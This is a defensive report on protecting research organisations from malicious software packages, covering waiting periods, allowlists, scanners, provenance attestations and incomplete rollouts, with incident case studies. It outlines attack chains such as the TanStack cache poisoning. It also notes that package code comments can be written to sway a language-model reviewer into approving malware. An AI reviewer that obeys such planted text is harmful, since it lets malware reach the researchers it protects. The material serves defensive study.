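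A waiting-period setting can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release, although the project required a seven-day wait. The project used an old version of pnpm, a JavaScript installer, that did not support the setting and ignored it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) adds that credentials stolen through the package contributed to a malicious release of an Nx tool a week later. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that npm and pnpm now stop with an error on unrecognised settings. Research machines often have several copies of pip, one in each environment, and copies older than 26.1 cannot apply a rolling wait.

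Jurković's company enforces the rule on a proxy instead. The proxy hides any npm or PyPI release less than seven days old from its listings and blocks the file even if a lockfile lists it. Jurković argues that a setting protects only the project that contains it and would miss a forgotten build file or a colleague's laptop. The proxy also records who downloaded what, so after an attack the company can find which machines have the bad version.

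In its first twelve days the proxy refused 71 downloads, or about six a day for one company. Those that Jurković checked were all normal releases of common JavaScript tools. Most of the refusals probably caused little trouble, because an installer that isn't offered the newest version installs the one before. The proxy also refuses locked versions, which is stricter and causes more trouble. If a researcher outside the company locks a project on Monday with a release from Sunday, colleagues behind the proxy can't install it until the following Sunday. Bundler, the Ruby installer, lets locked versions through.

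Like any mirror, a centrally enforced waiting period protects only machines that have no other route to PyPI. It must also be applied to every machine, so the later section on workarounds covers OpenAI's unfinished rollout of such a rule.

### Mirrors that leave out the date

An installer can enforce a waiting period only if the package index provides each file's upload time. PyPI does, but Python's *PEP 700*, the 2022 standard that introduced the `upload-time` field, made it optional and added it only to the JSON version of an index's listings. Many mirrors still serve the older HTML version, which has no standard field for upload times. The earlier sections recommend installing through a mirror, but a group that uses one of these may be unable to enforce a waiting period.

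Starting with version 7.132, JFrog's Artifactory can supply the dates, but an administrator has to turn on an option called Simple JSON Format. Choy (2026) writes in *ARTIFACTORY*, a JFrog support article, that older versions lack this option and need an upgrade. Without the dates, according to Choy, the pip and uv options can produce errors or silently skip the date check. An error at least alerts people to the problem, but if the check is skipped, a research group can believe it has a seven-day wait while its installers take releases published that morning.

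Two quick tests show whether any given mirror, including Sonatype's Nexus, supports a waiting period. The administrator can request a package's listing in JSON and look for `upload-time` beside each file. A researcher can then ask the installer for a package with a cut-off date of a year ago and check whether it installs a version released after that date. Both tests are worth repeating after an upgrade to the mirror or the installer.

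Adding the field can also cause problems. ProGet, another commercial package server, began to supply dates in 2026, but it sometimes wrote fractions of a second with two digits, which the standard allows but Python 3.10 can't read. appplat_4310, a ProGet customer, found that recent versions of pip stopped working on Python 3.10, even when no waiting period was set, because pip reads the field on every install.

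Developers of Python's packaging tools have pressed other vendors for years to adopt the newer standards, with little success. Some users asked uv's developers to take the date from the web server's "last modified" header instead. The developers refused because that date is too unreliable; it may show only when the mirror copied the file. At least one company switched to a vendor whose server could enforce the cut-off date itself.

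PyTorch's index now includes upload times in its HTML listings. This goes beyond the standard, but uv reads them, so uv users can apply a waiting period to nightly builds. pip's manual says that `--uploaded-prior-to` is "Only effective when using indexes that provide upload-time metadata". A group that uses pip with PyTorch's index should run the test above before relying on the option.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

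*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a waiting period works only because people without one install the new release, get hacked and raise the alarm before everyone else installs it. If everyone waited a week, the first victims would appear a week later.

The model treats *T* as fixed, which may be wrong. Suppose only victims discover malware, and they need a time *d* after the first infections. If everyone waits for *c*, the malware stays public for *c* + *d*, and *r* × *d* installs are exposed however long the wait is. If scanners discover it instead, they start at upload, so waiting doesn't change *T*, and any wait longer than *T* protects everybody.

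Supporters of waiting say that scanners find most malicious releases. Security companies compete to be the first to report an attack because it brings them publicity, as one participant points out in the thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*. These companies can examine a package before any customer installs it.

The March LiteLLM attack supports the critics. PyPI credits 13 reports from users, and the FutureSearch engineer noticed the malware only because a bug in it froze the laptop. If everyone, including that engineer, had waited three days to install the release, users might have discovered the malware three days later. A user also found the XZ backdoor.

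The Lightning attack suggests the opposite, though less clearly than it first seems. Sonatype writes that version 2.6.2 had already drawn suspicion when the attacker published 2.6.3, only 13 minutes later. A scanner seems the most likely source, since few people could have examined 11 megabytes of scrambled code in that time. But Jurković credits Lightning's community with raising the alarm within 42 minutes. Both accounts can be true, because a scanner's warning does not remove a release until somebody acts on it.

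Security professionals also caught other attacks early. When attackers hijacked the TanStack JavaScript packages in May 2026, the security company StepSecurity opened a public issue 26 minutes after the first malicious release. PyPI's system automatically quarantined `telnyx` based on reports from people PyPI trusts. So scanners and researchers don't need victims to find some attacks, perhaps most of the crude ones, but the LiteLLM case shows that PyPI can't yet rely on them to catch attacks on every popular package.

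Waiting is still far from universal. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. An organisation that waits seven days currently gets nearly the full benefit, whoever finds the malware. The fairness complaint is still valid, but it supports changing how indexes work, as the essay proposes.

Under that proposal, PyPI would hold every new release in a queue for a few days before anyone could install it. Scanners could examine the release, volunteers could test it, and the project's maintainers would get a notice that it was coming. The notice might be the most useful part, because Microsoft's staff would have learned of an unauthorized Agent Framework release before it reached anyone. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. Unlike a setting in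 pip or uv, the queue would also protect people who never configure anything.

A queue at the package index would delay every ordinary release, and somebody would have to decide quickly which security fixes may skip it. The essay proposes that companies in a hurry pay for faster review. PyPI has no such queue, so for now a research organisation has to impose the wait itself.

### Waiting for last night's build

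Suppose PyTorch's developers merge a fix on Friday 4 December 2026 and it appears in Saturday's nightly build. With no wait, a researcher can install it on Saturday. A three-day wait delays that to Tuesday 8 December, and a seven-day wait to Saturday 12 December. The researcher can still get a new build every day, but each will be three or seven days old.

Many people who use nightly builds could accept a waiting period. A group that needs support for a new GPU can usually use a build from last week, which still comes out well before the next stable release. PyTorch's index keeps about 60 days of builds, so a seven-day wait leaves about 53 days to install each one. A waiting period doesn't work for someone who has to test last night's change, such as a vLLM developer checking whether it broke vLLM. Without an exemption, that person will find a way around the rule.

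Exempting PyTorch's index from the waiting period removes protection against a hijack of PyTorch's own build system or server. A malicious nightly build would reach the researcher within hours, and PyPI's quarantine would not help because the file isn't on PyPI. The loss may be limited, because a wait achieves little unless someone examines the builds during it, and fewer outsiders probably scan these. But nothing else in the usual setup would stop a malicious build, since PyTorch's files have no provenance attestations and a fresh lockfile would record the malicious file's hash.

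Exempting an index from the wait is safer than exempting a package name. If users had lifted the wait only for PyTorch's index during the torchtriton attack, a three-day wait would still have hidden the malicious copy on PyPI for the first three days, and a seven-day wait would have hidden it until PyTorch found the attack. Exempting the name `torchtriton` would have let PyPI's copy in immediately. Bundler avoids this problem by setting the wait for each index. uv's `exclude-newer-package` works by name, so every exempted package also needs to be tied to PyTorch's index with the `explicit = true` arrangement described earlier.

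The exemption can be narrower still. Setting the wait for `torch` to zero would admit every future nightly on the day it appears. A fixed date admits the build that the researcher needs and nothing after it:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"
exclude-newer-package = { torch = "2026-12-05T23:59:59Z" }
```

`torch` may require a companion package built on the same night, such as `pytorch-triton`, which needs the same date. The other dependencies still wait seven days. The researcher has to change the date for each new nightly, which takes a few seconds and records in the project file when someone chose to skip the wait. pip has no equivalent, so its users need two commands. The first installs the nightly and its companions with `P0D` and `--no-deps`, and the second installs everything else under the normal wait.

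## Allowlists and approval queues

A waiting period gives other people time to find malware, so it doesn't help much with a library that hardly anyone else examines. An allowlist requires someone in the organisation to decide whether to allow a library before it is first installed. The protection this gives depends on what that person approves and what they can find out beforehand. The main drawback is the time researchers spend waiting for an answer.

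### What an organisation can approve

An entry on an allowlist can cover a package name, one version, one file or everything from a certain publisher.

| Approved item | Example | What can still get in | What needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `litellm` | The next hijacked release | New packages |
| Version | `litellm` 1.106.2 | A file that someone adds to that version later | Every new release |
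| File hash | One wheel of `litellm` 1.106.2 | Malware that the reviewer missed in that file | Every new release, for each platform |
| Publisher | Everything from LiteLLM's release system | Malware from a compromised release system | New publishers |

Approving packages by name takes the least work and is enough to stop look-alikes. But an organisation that had approved the name `litellm` would have let in all three malicious releases of 2026. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on malware detection, also points out that PyPI's rules allow a new owner to take over an unmaintained package, and the approval would then cover the new owner's code.

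Approving each version blocks a hijacked release until someone has looked at it, but every update needs a new request. Approving by file hash also keeps out files added to a version later, as in the `umap` case. This adds no work for the reviewer, who can approve the version while the system records the hashes of the files that exist at that moment.

Approving a publisher suits large vendors such as NVIDIA, which publish dozens of packages. The organisation needs a way to verify the publisher, such as a provenance attestation or an index that only the vendor can upload to.

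An organisation that approves only names can add a waiting period as a guard against hijacked releases.

### Allowlists of programs

Many IT departments already run allowlists for executables rather than packages. The operating system checks each program before it starts, usually by hash, location or developer signature, and blocks anything unapproved. AppLocker does this on Windows and Santa on macOS.

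Researchers need Python, so the IT department approves the Python interpreter. When a researcher runs `python train.py`, the operating system starts Python and treats `train.py` and every package it imports as files that Python reads. Approving the interpreter therefore in effect approves every script it runs.

An executable allowlist would have let through the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware consisted of Python files that run whenever any Python process starts. Such an allowlist might have hindered the Lightning malware of April 2026, which downloaded a separate program to run its JavaScript if the machine didn't have one.

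Some of these tools can also check the compiled libraries that Python loads. This is awkward in machine learning, because researchers often compile GPU code and each build has a new hash. If pip installs packages in the same folders where researchers build their code, an IT department that exempts those folders also exempts the packages. An organisation that says it uses "allowlisting" may therefore have no control over Python packages.

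### From request to decision

A researcher who requests `somelib` should include the package version (such as 1.2), the platform and the Python version, because a package can have different dependencies on different machines. It also helps to say which project needs the package and what credentials are stored on that project's machines.

The approval system then works out the transitive dependencies. It should do this on a disposable machine without credentials, because this step can run build code. Say the result is 14 packages, 11 of them already approved. That leaves `somelib` and two others to review. If the form had covered only `somelib`, the installation would have failed after approval, and the researcher would have had to submit another request.

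The system then downloads the files to a holding area and automatically checks the project's age, the similarity of its name to those of better-known projects, lists of known malware, and the results of a scanner. A ten-day-old bug-fix release of an approved package, from the usual publisher and with no new startup files, is a reasonable candidate for approval without human review.

A reviewer handles the rest and can approve a package, reject it, or allow it only on machines that hold nothing sensitive. After an approval, the system should copy the checked files into the curated index. If it fetched them from PyPI again, it might pick up a file that someone had added in the meantime.

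Approvals should also expire, perhaps after a year. Otherwise the list fills up with packages that nobody uses or watches. Expiry can block new projects from using a package while leaving the stored files available for rerunning old experiments. A credible malware report should end the approval immediately.

### How long researchers wait

A simple formula from queueing theory gives a feel for the delay. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ a day and reviewers can handle μ a day, the mean time from submission to decision is

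W = 1 / (μ − λ).

The figures below are illustrative and assume capacity for 50 requests a day.

| Requests a day | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 days | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 days | 9 |
| 48 | 0.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 50 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A 9% increase in requests, from 45 to 49, makes the mean time five times as long. Requests arrive unevenly, and a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear the backlog from a busy morning. A manager who sees reviewers busy 98% of the time may think the team is the right size, while researchers wait a full working day for each package.

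The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of each other and that one reviewer, or a team acting as one, takes them in order. Transitive dependencies break the first assumption and also raise the load. Suppose each request brings two unapproved dependencies that need their own review. Fifteen requests a day then add up to 45 packages, and the mean time is 0.2 days. A sixteenth request raises the mean time to 0.5 days, and a seventeenth brings the total to 51 packages, more than the team can handle. The real delays would be somewhat longer, because packages arrive in batches and the researcher can't start until the last one in the batch has been reviewed.

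Approving each version separately adds steady work for reviewers. If an organisation has 300 approved packages and each has one release a month, reviewers face 3,600 releases a year, or about 14 per working day, on top of requests for new packages. They can skip most of these releases, since researchers rarely need every version.

Coding agents can lengthen approval queues by requesting more packages than a person would. A person who needs a plotting library picks one and requests it, while an agent may try four in an afternoon and discard three. If one agent does this every day in an organisation that already has 45 requests a day, the total rises to 49 and everyone waits five times as long. Agents should probably use the approved list by default, with a person deciding whether a new package is worth requesting.

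Hiring more reviewers greatly shortens the wait when the queue is near capacity. If reviewers can handle 60 requests a day instead of 50, the wait at 49 requests a day falls from one eight-hour working day to about 45 minutes. Automatically approving routine updates has a similar effect because it removes requests from the queue.

Some delay is useful, though, because it works like a waiting period. A one-day queue would have kept out LiteLLM 1.107.0 even if the reviewer had missed the problem. The fast automatic route for updates lacks this benefit unless the organisation adds a waiting period there too. A reviewer can examine a release while it waits, so the two delays can overlap.

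### What a reviewer can see

If one person reviews 50 packages in an eight-hour day, each package gets 9.6 minutes. That is enough time to check whether a project has a real history, whether its name looks right and what has changed since the previous release, but not to read the code of a large library.

Singh compared LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the project's public code, which shows what a careful reviewer might have noticed. The malware was in three files, `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`, which were in the wheel but not in the public repository or the source distribution. The source distribution had one suspicious line in its build settings, `data = "cook"`, which told the build tool to copy a folder named `cook` into the wheel, but the source distribution didn't include that folder.

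A reviewer who read only the code on GitHub would have approved the release, but could have spotted the problem within a minute by opening the wheel. Its file list showed a 12-byte `.pth` file and a `sitecustomize.py` that earlier releases didn't have. An automatic check can spot such additions just as well. A rule that blocks any update that adds a startup file would have caught this release and version 1.82.8 in March. It would have missed 1.82.7, whose code ran only on import, and it would sometimes block legitimate packages that use startup files. It should also cover the new `.start` files.

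Comparing a release with its source code gives a less clear signal. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to code labelled 1.108.0, and the source distribution matched a later revision except for five edited files. Four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in the previous genuine release, so a reviewer who had checked earlier versions would be used to such mismatches.

### How accurate malware scanners are

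Scanners check a package's code for warning signs, or run the package in isolation and monitor what it does. Their published accuracy tends to be high. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) quotes 95.99% for DySec, which monitors running packages, and 98.43% for PypiGuard, which combines package metadata with the functions the code calls.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it depends heavily on how much malware is in the test set. Malware is rare on PyPI. In one sample of uploads, described below, researchers confirmed that 113 of 64,348 packages were malicious. A scanner that approved every package in that sample would have been about 99.8% accurate.

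Whether a scanner is usable depends largely on how many false alarms it raises. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* cites earlier work that found false-alarm rates of 15 to 30% and more than 4,000 false alerts a week. It warns that people respond by turning the tools off or loosening their settings. *CHASE* cites a survey in which operators of package indexes called false alarms a major barrier to automatic scanning.

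Newer scanners seem to do much better. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned every package uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, the sample of 64,348 mentioned above, and flagged 144. Two of the researchers checked each one, consulting an outside security expert on doubtful cases, and confirmed 113 as malicious. The other 31 were false alarms, about 0.05% of the packages scanned. Of these, 25 were test packages and six were pranks, including `crazy-thursday`, which displays messages about Crazy Thursday.

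The trial's detection rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the other 64,204 packages for malware that MalGuard had missed. Laboratory tests can measure detection rates, but they use malware that somebody has already caught. Neither kind of study provides much evidence about how well scanners detect malware that a patient attacker has already tested against them.

A scanner's operator can also choose how many false alarms to tolerate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes two 37-day trials of the same tool. For PyPI's maintainers, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of 91,949 packages, the tool found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day and raised 2 false alarms. For a large software company, they allowed a rate of 10%. The tool scanned 1,596 packages in use there and raised 1.24 false alarms a day, which the security team could check in a few minutes. The same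 setting would raise too many false alarms on PyPI, where the tool had far more packages to scan.

### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose 10,000 new releases include 20 malicious ones, roughly the proportion in the MalGuard trial. A scanner with an illustrative detection rate of 95% would catch 19 and miss one. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it flags the 9,980 harmless releases.

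| False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 1,497 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, five alarms out of six are wrong.

An organisation's own queue probably contains less malware than PyPI as a whole, because researchers mostly ask for packages that other people use. Suppose it receives 45 requests each working day, about 11,250 a year, and one of them is malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewers get 4 or 5 false alarms a day, which is manageable. But over the year they clear about 1,125 harmless packages and have to recognise the one malicious package. By then most of them will expect every alarm to be false, which worries me more than the workload.

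### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a package in seconds, so it could in principle review every request more closely than a person with ten minutes. The evidence is encouraging, although much of it comes from old models. *MalTotal* (2026) compared several models as the reading component of a malware detector and found that none was best in every programming language. GPT-4o scored highest on Python, while DeepSeek V3 offered the best balance of cost and performance. To check whether the models had memorised known malware, *MalTotal* also tested 260 malicious packages, half of them Python, that came out after both models, and performance stayed strong.

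Language models can be inconsistent when judging whether a package is malicious. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a tool that explores the paths a program could take and gives a language model a record of what the code did. The tool reported 222 packages as malicious, with ten false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from the model, which sometimes called a package malware even though the record clearly showed that the user controlled the behaviour. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites other comparisons that found frequent false alarms and different answers to the same question. Newer models may well be better at this.

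The files given to a model matter as much as its ability. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) tested four models by collecting all the Python scripts in a package, putting `setup.py` and `__init__.py` first, and cutting the text to fit the model's limit. That order makes sense for most malware, but including only Python scripts leaves out the `.pth` file where LiteLLM 1.82.8 kept its startup code and the 11 megabytes of JavaScript in Lightning. For updates, it would be better to give the model every file that changed since the last approved version, which is usually far less text than the whole package.

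An attacker can also add code comments meant to get the model to approve the package. A model's approval should therefore not override a simple rule, such as the one about new startup files.

### What a provenance attestation proves

An attestation lets a reviewer check where a file came from without reading the file's contents. When a project's release workflow runs on a service such as GitHub, the service issues a short-lived identity token that records the repository and the workflow. A signing service checks the token, and the workflow signs a statement that links this identity to the file's hash. PyPI and npm can accept the same kind of token instead of a stored password, which is called trusted publishing.

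The approval system has to check that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the file, and that the repository is the one the organisation expects. Without the last check, an attacker could build malware in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it. If the last twenty releases had attestations and the newest has none, someone may have uploaded it with a stolen password. Looking for missing attestations would not have helped against the March attack on LiteLLM, because the project adopted trusted publishing only afterwards.

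The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026 got past all of these checks, because the attacker published malicious versions through the project's real release workflow. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes how it happened:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from a copy of the repository. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges.
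2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files. They read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The result was 84 malicious files across 42 packages. Their attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages. OpenAI was among the organisations affected, as the next section describes. Two of the packages were on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python library for Mistral's models, according to LiteLLM.

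SLSA argues that the weakness was in the build service, because one build could tamper with another's cache and reach the signing identity. SLSA Level 3 forbids both, but npm's attestations met only Level 2, though some reports wrongly described the TanStack packages as Level 3. A stricter build service would have blocked this route, but even Level 3 doesn't show that the source code is harmless.

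The one clue was that both workflow runs that published malware had ended in failure. Standard tools for checking attestations don't check whether the run failed, but an approval system could look up the run and refuse the package if it had.

Rebuilding the package from its public source on separate machines gives stronger protection, since a poisoned cache at the original project doesn't affect the new build. This takes minutes for a small Python library and much longer for PyTorch. Compiled files often differ slightly between builds even when nobody has tampered with them, so a reviewer can't always check the rebuild against the original by comparing hashes.

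### Two approvals, one attacker

After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff strengthened their release process by moving releases to a separate repository, adopting trusted publishing and signing their container images, according to Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. The October attacker still got a malicious release through.

Jensen and Wang report that the attacker already held stolen GitHub tokens belonging to an owner and two engineers. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release repository approved in the usual way, but failed because so few people could approve it, and then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release Pipeline* (2026), the change made the release system fetch its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`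 instead of `BerriAI/litellm`, names that differ only by a hyphen.

A release still needed approval, normally from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed the rule so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, so the two engineers' tokens were enough. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could also have removed the original rule. They think the attacker used two identities to make the logs look normal.

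An outside researcher reported the malware about 26 minutes after it appeared, but PyPI took another 77 minutes to quarantine it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 and that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

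If reviewers approve packages in an organisation's queue from an ordinary browser session, malware that steals one researcher's session and one reviewer's session can submit a package and approve it. Requiring the reviewer to touch a hardware security key for each approval makes this much harder. Changing the approval rules should also require a key touch and alert someone who can't change them. Otherwise, an administrator's token is enough to bypass the queue. A rush of urgent requests is a poor reason to relax the rules for everyone.

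### Look-alike and invented names

Allowlists work best against packages that nobody meant to install. If a researcher types `reqeusts`, the installation fails before any code runs because the curated index doesn't have that package, no matter how long the fake has been on PyPI. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole Amazon credentials and collected 37,100 downloads while it was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, which is too long for any realistic waiting period to have blocked it.

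Names invented by coding models are a newer source of such mistakes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), the most recent large measurement, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of the package names in their answers did not exist, and the range for Python alone was 4.4 to 6.0%. A 2024 study with the same questions found 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so open models seem to have caught up while the best commercial models have barely improved. Newer models may have different rates.

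All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 of them for Python. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, and Churilov estimates that a search for such names costs about $1,160. Few people seem to be exploiting this yet. Only about 1% of the invented names had an owner six months later, and one of those packages contained malware. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the indexes had since removed.

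An allowlist blocks an invented package name whether or not anyone has registered it. But the researcher or agent may then submit the name to the approval queue, where a reviewer who checks only that the package exists may approve it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as look-alikes or low-quality placeholders. It counts such packages as inventions, whereas Churilov counts only names that did not exist when the model produced them. A reviewer should ask where the name came from and treat a new project with no history as suspect.

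Models sometimes write correct code but the wrong install command, because a Python package and the module it provides can have different names. For example, code that uses the OpenCV vision library imports `cv2`, but the package is called `opencv-python`. An approval system can keep a list of these pairs and suggest the approved package immediately, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for a reviewer to handle the request. Coding agents can check the same list before installing anything.

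## Workarounds, exceptions and incomplete rollout

An allowlist or a waiting period protects only the machines and tools that apply it. In May 2026, malicious TanStack packages reached two OpenAI employees' devices while the company was still rolling out settings that would have blocked them. In other organisations, people have switched off controls, usually to get their work done.

### OpenAI's unfinished rollout

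The rollout followed an earlier attack, on 31 March 2026, in which an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The job signed the company's Mac apps, so it had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration mistake. The job identified one of its components by a movable tag instead of a fixed commit ID and had no minimum release age for new packages. OpenAI thought the certificate had probably not been stolen, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps, but replaced it anyway.

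The company then sped up work on its defences. It tightened credential protection in its build pipeline, set a minimum release age in its package managers and added software to check the provenance of new packages. When the TanStack attack came on 11 May, six weeks after the Axios attack, only some devices had the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the two affected devices did not have them. The minimum release age is probably the setting that would have helped, since the malicious packages had valid attestations and so could have passed a provenance check.

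The malware used the two employees' access to enter a limited number of internal code repositories and stole some credentials from them. OpenAI says the malware took nothing else from the repositories. The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or production systems, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps, all of which the company replaced as a precaution. Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June, five weeks after the deadline for the update that followed the Axios attack.

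A phased rollout is sensible because a bad setting could stop everyone from installing anything, but machines still waiting for the settings have no more protection than before. OpenAI has not published how many devices already had the settings or whether any of them blocked a malicious package, so outsiders cannot tell how much the partial rollout helped.

The case is also weak evidence about researchers in particular. OpenAI did not say what jobs the two employees held, and the packages were JavaScript, which is more common in web and app development than in model training. There is also no indication in OpenAI's account that either employee had avoided the settings.

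The gap in May needs no special explanation, because six weeks is not a long time to change settings across a large company. But competitive pressure may have slowed security work at OpenAI more generally. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff who raised concerns came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

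### What 95% coverage leaves open

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines and enforces a waiting period on 95% of them. The other 50 can still install a malicious release on the day it appears. If each unprotected machine has a chance *p* of doing so during one attack, and the machines are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* unprotected machines becomes infected is

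1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The values of *p* below are illustrative.

| Chance for each unprotected machine | No rule, 1,000 unprotected | 95% coverage, 50 unprotected | 99% coverage, 10 unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 39% | 10% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 92% | 40% |

These figures are for a single attack. With ten attacks a year and a 1% chance in each, the chance of at least one infection over the year is 99% at 95% coverage and 63% at 99% coverage.

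The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) describes how an attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after compromising one employee's device. The device had a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) traces that version to the TanStack attack, in which hackers compromised an Nx developer's system. This was the contributor whose old copy of pnpm silently ignored the project's seven-day wait, so that failure contributed to the theft at GitHub.

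Cleanup after an attack can also fail because of a single omission. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, was another victim of the TanStack attack. It replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed, but missed one. Three days after the infection, an attacker used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, and later demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attacker did not get into customers' production systems. The company still stopped all non-critical code changes for more than a week and checked 1,200 repositories for tampering.

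Partial coverage still helps against untargeted attacks. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of infection, protecting 95% of them cuts the expected number of infections from 10 to 0.5. An attacker who collects credentials from thousands of victims may never use those of a particular company. With fewer infected machines, a company also has fewer credentials to replace and is less likely to miss one as Grafana Labs did.

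The rule's benefit depends on which machines it leaves unprotected. These often belong to people who asked for an exemption because they frequently install new packages. If 50 of 1,000 machines are unprotected and install new releases ten times as often as the others, the 950 protected machines account for 950 of every 1,450 such installs. The rule then removes 66% of the exposure, instead of the 95% it would remove if every machine installed new releases at the same rate.

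Partial coverage is also much weaker if malware can spread from the first machine, or if every machine can reach the same repositories. It does little against an attacker who is targeting the organisation specifically, because they can try one employee after another until one has a machine without the rule.

### Deadlines, missing packages and broken builds

OpenAI's gap would have closed when the rollout finished, but a gap that somebody opens on purpose can last much longer. Few people publish accounts of how they got around their employer's rules, so most documented cases come from incident reports, bug trackers and interviews.

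Urgent work is one documented reason for relaxing controls. LiteLLM relaxed its release approvals in October 2026 so that it could publish fixes more often, and the attack came that same week. A waiting period can also delay security fixes. In *How We're Protecting Our Newsroom from npm Supply Chain Attacks*, an account of a trial at the Seattle Times, Sobol gives the example of a critical flaw in React, a JavaScript library, in December 2025. The newspaper's developers could not sensibly have waited to install the patch. Similarly, a researcher might plausibly lift the wait the night before a conference deadline because a new release fixes a crash.

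If a package is missing from the mirror, there may be no approved way to get it. ICPSR's *Virtual Data Enclave*, a guide from a social-science data archive, describes an isolated network with its own copy of CRAN, the main public index for the R language. The archive forbids packages from anywhere else, and the machines' lack of internet access largely enforces that rule.

On an ordinary laptop, a researcher can get around a missing package in other ways. Adding a public index beside the internal one brings back dependency confusion. If the researcher instead copies the library's source code into the project, the mirror has no record of it, and nobody will know to update the copy when someone finds a flaw. A researcher might plausibly do either without meaning any harm to the organisation.

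Broken builds put people under similar pressure. *Open Source Software* (2022), which proposes a way for organisations to control their use of open-source libraries, warns that developers get frustrated when a build fails late because they chose an unapproved library. It recommends a web page where they can look up approved versions before they start. Someone fixing a failed build mainly wants the error to go away, and switching off the check is often faster than fixing the cause. One documented example is the guide that recommends uv's unsafe index setting to get around PyTorch's old `numpy`, and pip's new `--no-require-hashes` switch could easily be used the same way.

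### Tools the policy never covered

People sometimes bypass a policy without deciding to, because it covers one installer and the software arrives through another. The GitHub breach is a documented case, since a waiting period for Python or JavaScript packages does not apply to extensions that an editor installs from its own marketplace.

A second case came in October 2026. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, reported a backdoor in version 2.1.313 of the official extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on the Cursor editor's marketplace. The extension tried to set up lasting remote access over SSH on macOS, Linux and Windows, but the code for some of these systems had bugs. It also collected information about the machine, according to Arghire (2026) in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*. An extension runs with the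 user's permissions, so it can read the same keys and code as a malicious Python package. Checking the publisher's name would not have raised suspicion.

Security staff have begun to notice this gap. In September 2025, ten practitioners from eight companies met to discuss software supply chains. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants now counted editors, plugins and developers' own machines as part of the supply chain, and that some companies were adding scanners to their editors.

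Other routes are plausible in any research group:

- **Conda.** It has its own settings and package sources, so a rule in the configuration of pip or uv does not affect it.
- **Containers.** pip inside a container does not normally read the host machine's settings, and a ready-made container image comes with packages that somebody else chose.
- **Personal machines.** The organisation does not manage them, but a researcher may keep a cloud key on one to check on a training job at the weekend.

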